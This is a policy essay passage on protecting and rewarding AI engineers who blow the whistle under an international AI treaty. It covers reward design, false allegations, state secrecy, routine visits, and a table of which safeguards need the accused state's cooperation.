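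The verification body could make the offer less threatening by paying everyone from a common fund and arranging asylum in countries outside the rivalry. It could also publish the amounts in advance and pay only for information about treaty violations. Baker and his coauthors think that states that wouldn't accept espionage may accept a formal whistleblower programme as legitimate. That seems plausible for the routine visits, which apply to both sides equally, but less so for very large rewards. Beri and Baker suggest paying AI whistleblowers a larger share of penalties than the SEC does, to make up for the lucrative careers they could lose. That might suit a national programme, but in a treaty it would strengthen the suspicion that one side was buying the other's engineers.

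Rewards could also encourage false allegations, and a rival government might invent a report to get inspectors into a military base. The draft limits challenge inspections to 20 a year in each country, so many false reports could use up the inspections needed for real ones. Beri and Baker argue that the number of false reports matters less than how often they succeed. If a state expected punishment whether or not it complied, it would have less reason to comply.

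That is a good argument for paying rewards only after independent confirmation, as Baker and his coauthors propose. Protection shouldn't depend on confirmation, because the engineer can't check her suspicion against the government's files. The draft sensibly protects people who give credible information in good faith.

Governments' need to protect secrets is a more serious obstacle. Harack and his coauthors note that Saddam Hussein obstructed UN weapons inspectors partly because he feared they would learn how his security forces protected him and foreign powers would use the information to attack him. Even a government that was keeping the treaty might refuse to let its AI engineers talk privately to foreigners. Limits on what engineers may disclose address part of this concern, because the verification body can investigate a hidden data centre with little more than its address and a description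 of what is inside.

Limiting officials to questions that both sides had agreed on in advance would also create a risk for whistleblowers. Employees could tell their government if an official pressed them for anything else. This would help to catch spying, but it would also give security officers an excuse to interrogate everyone who came back from a visit. An engineer who had reported a breach would then have to lie convincingly to her own government. A treaty could let employees complain about improper questions while forbidding the government to question them about their visits. That ban would be hard to enforce, but an employee could report a violation at the next visit.

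### What other countries can do alone

Wasil and his coauthors classify whistleblowing as a method that countries can use without the accused state's permission. Baker and colleagues agree that a programme could run without that permission, but say that important parts, such as the regular visits, depend on it. The two positions are close, because Wasil and his coauthors also recommend regular meetings with employees, since a determined government might block other contact. The table shows which parts of each safeguard depend on the accused state.

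| Safeguard | What other countries can do alone | What needs the accused state's cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic remedy | Almost nothing | Independent courts, and a government that obeys them |
| Anonymity | Run online channels and meet people who travel abroad | Routine visits, without surveillance or questioning afterwards |
| Guaranteed income | Support people who have left | Letting money reach relatives who stay |
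| Asylum for family | Promise entry in advance and issue travel documents | Letting the family leave, unless they escape |
| Reward | Pay from a common fund | Access to the site, if payment requires an inspection |
| Penalty on the state | Impose their own sanctions | Its vote, if the treaty requires consensus |

The visits are the most promising safeguard for the engineer, but they depend heavily on her government, which could agree to them when it signs the treaty and stop sending people once it has something to hide. Other states would notice that refusal, even though they might not detect a secret data centre. Baker and his coauthors note that a treaty can define a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself, and that other states can treat it as a sign of a more serious one.

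Negotiators should therefore try to include the visits in the treaty from the start, while every government still wants the others to accept them. Other countries can add asylum places and money later without anyone's permission. Those countries could also start with people who already travel, since an AI researcher attending a conference abroad can talk to an official there without a treaty. However, a government worried about whistleblowers may stop letting its researchers go.
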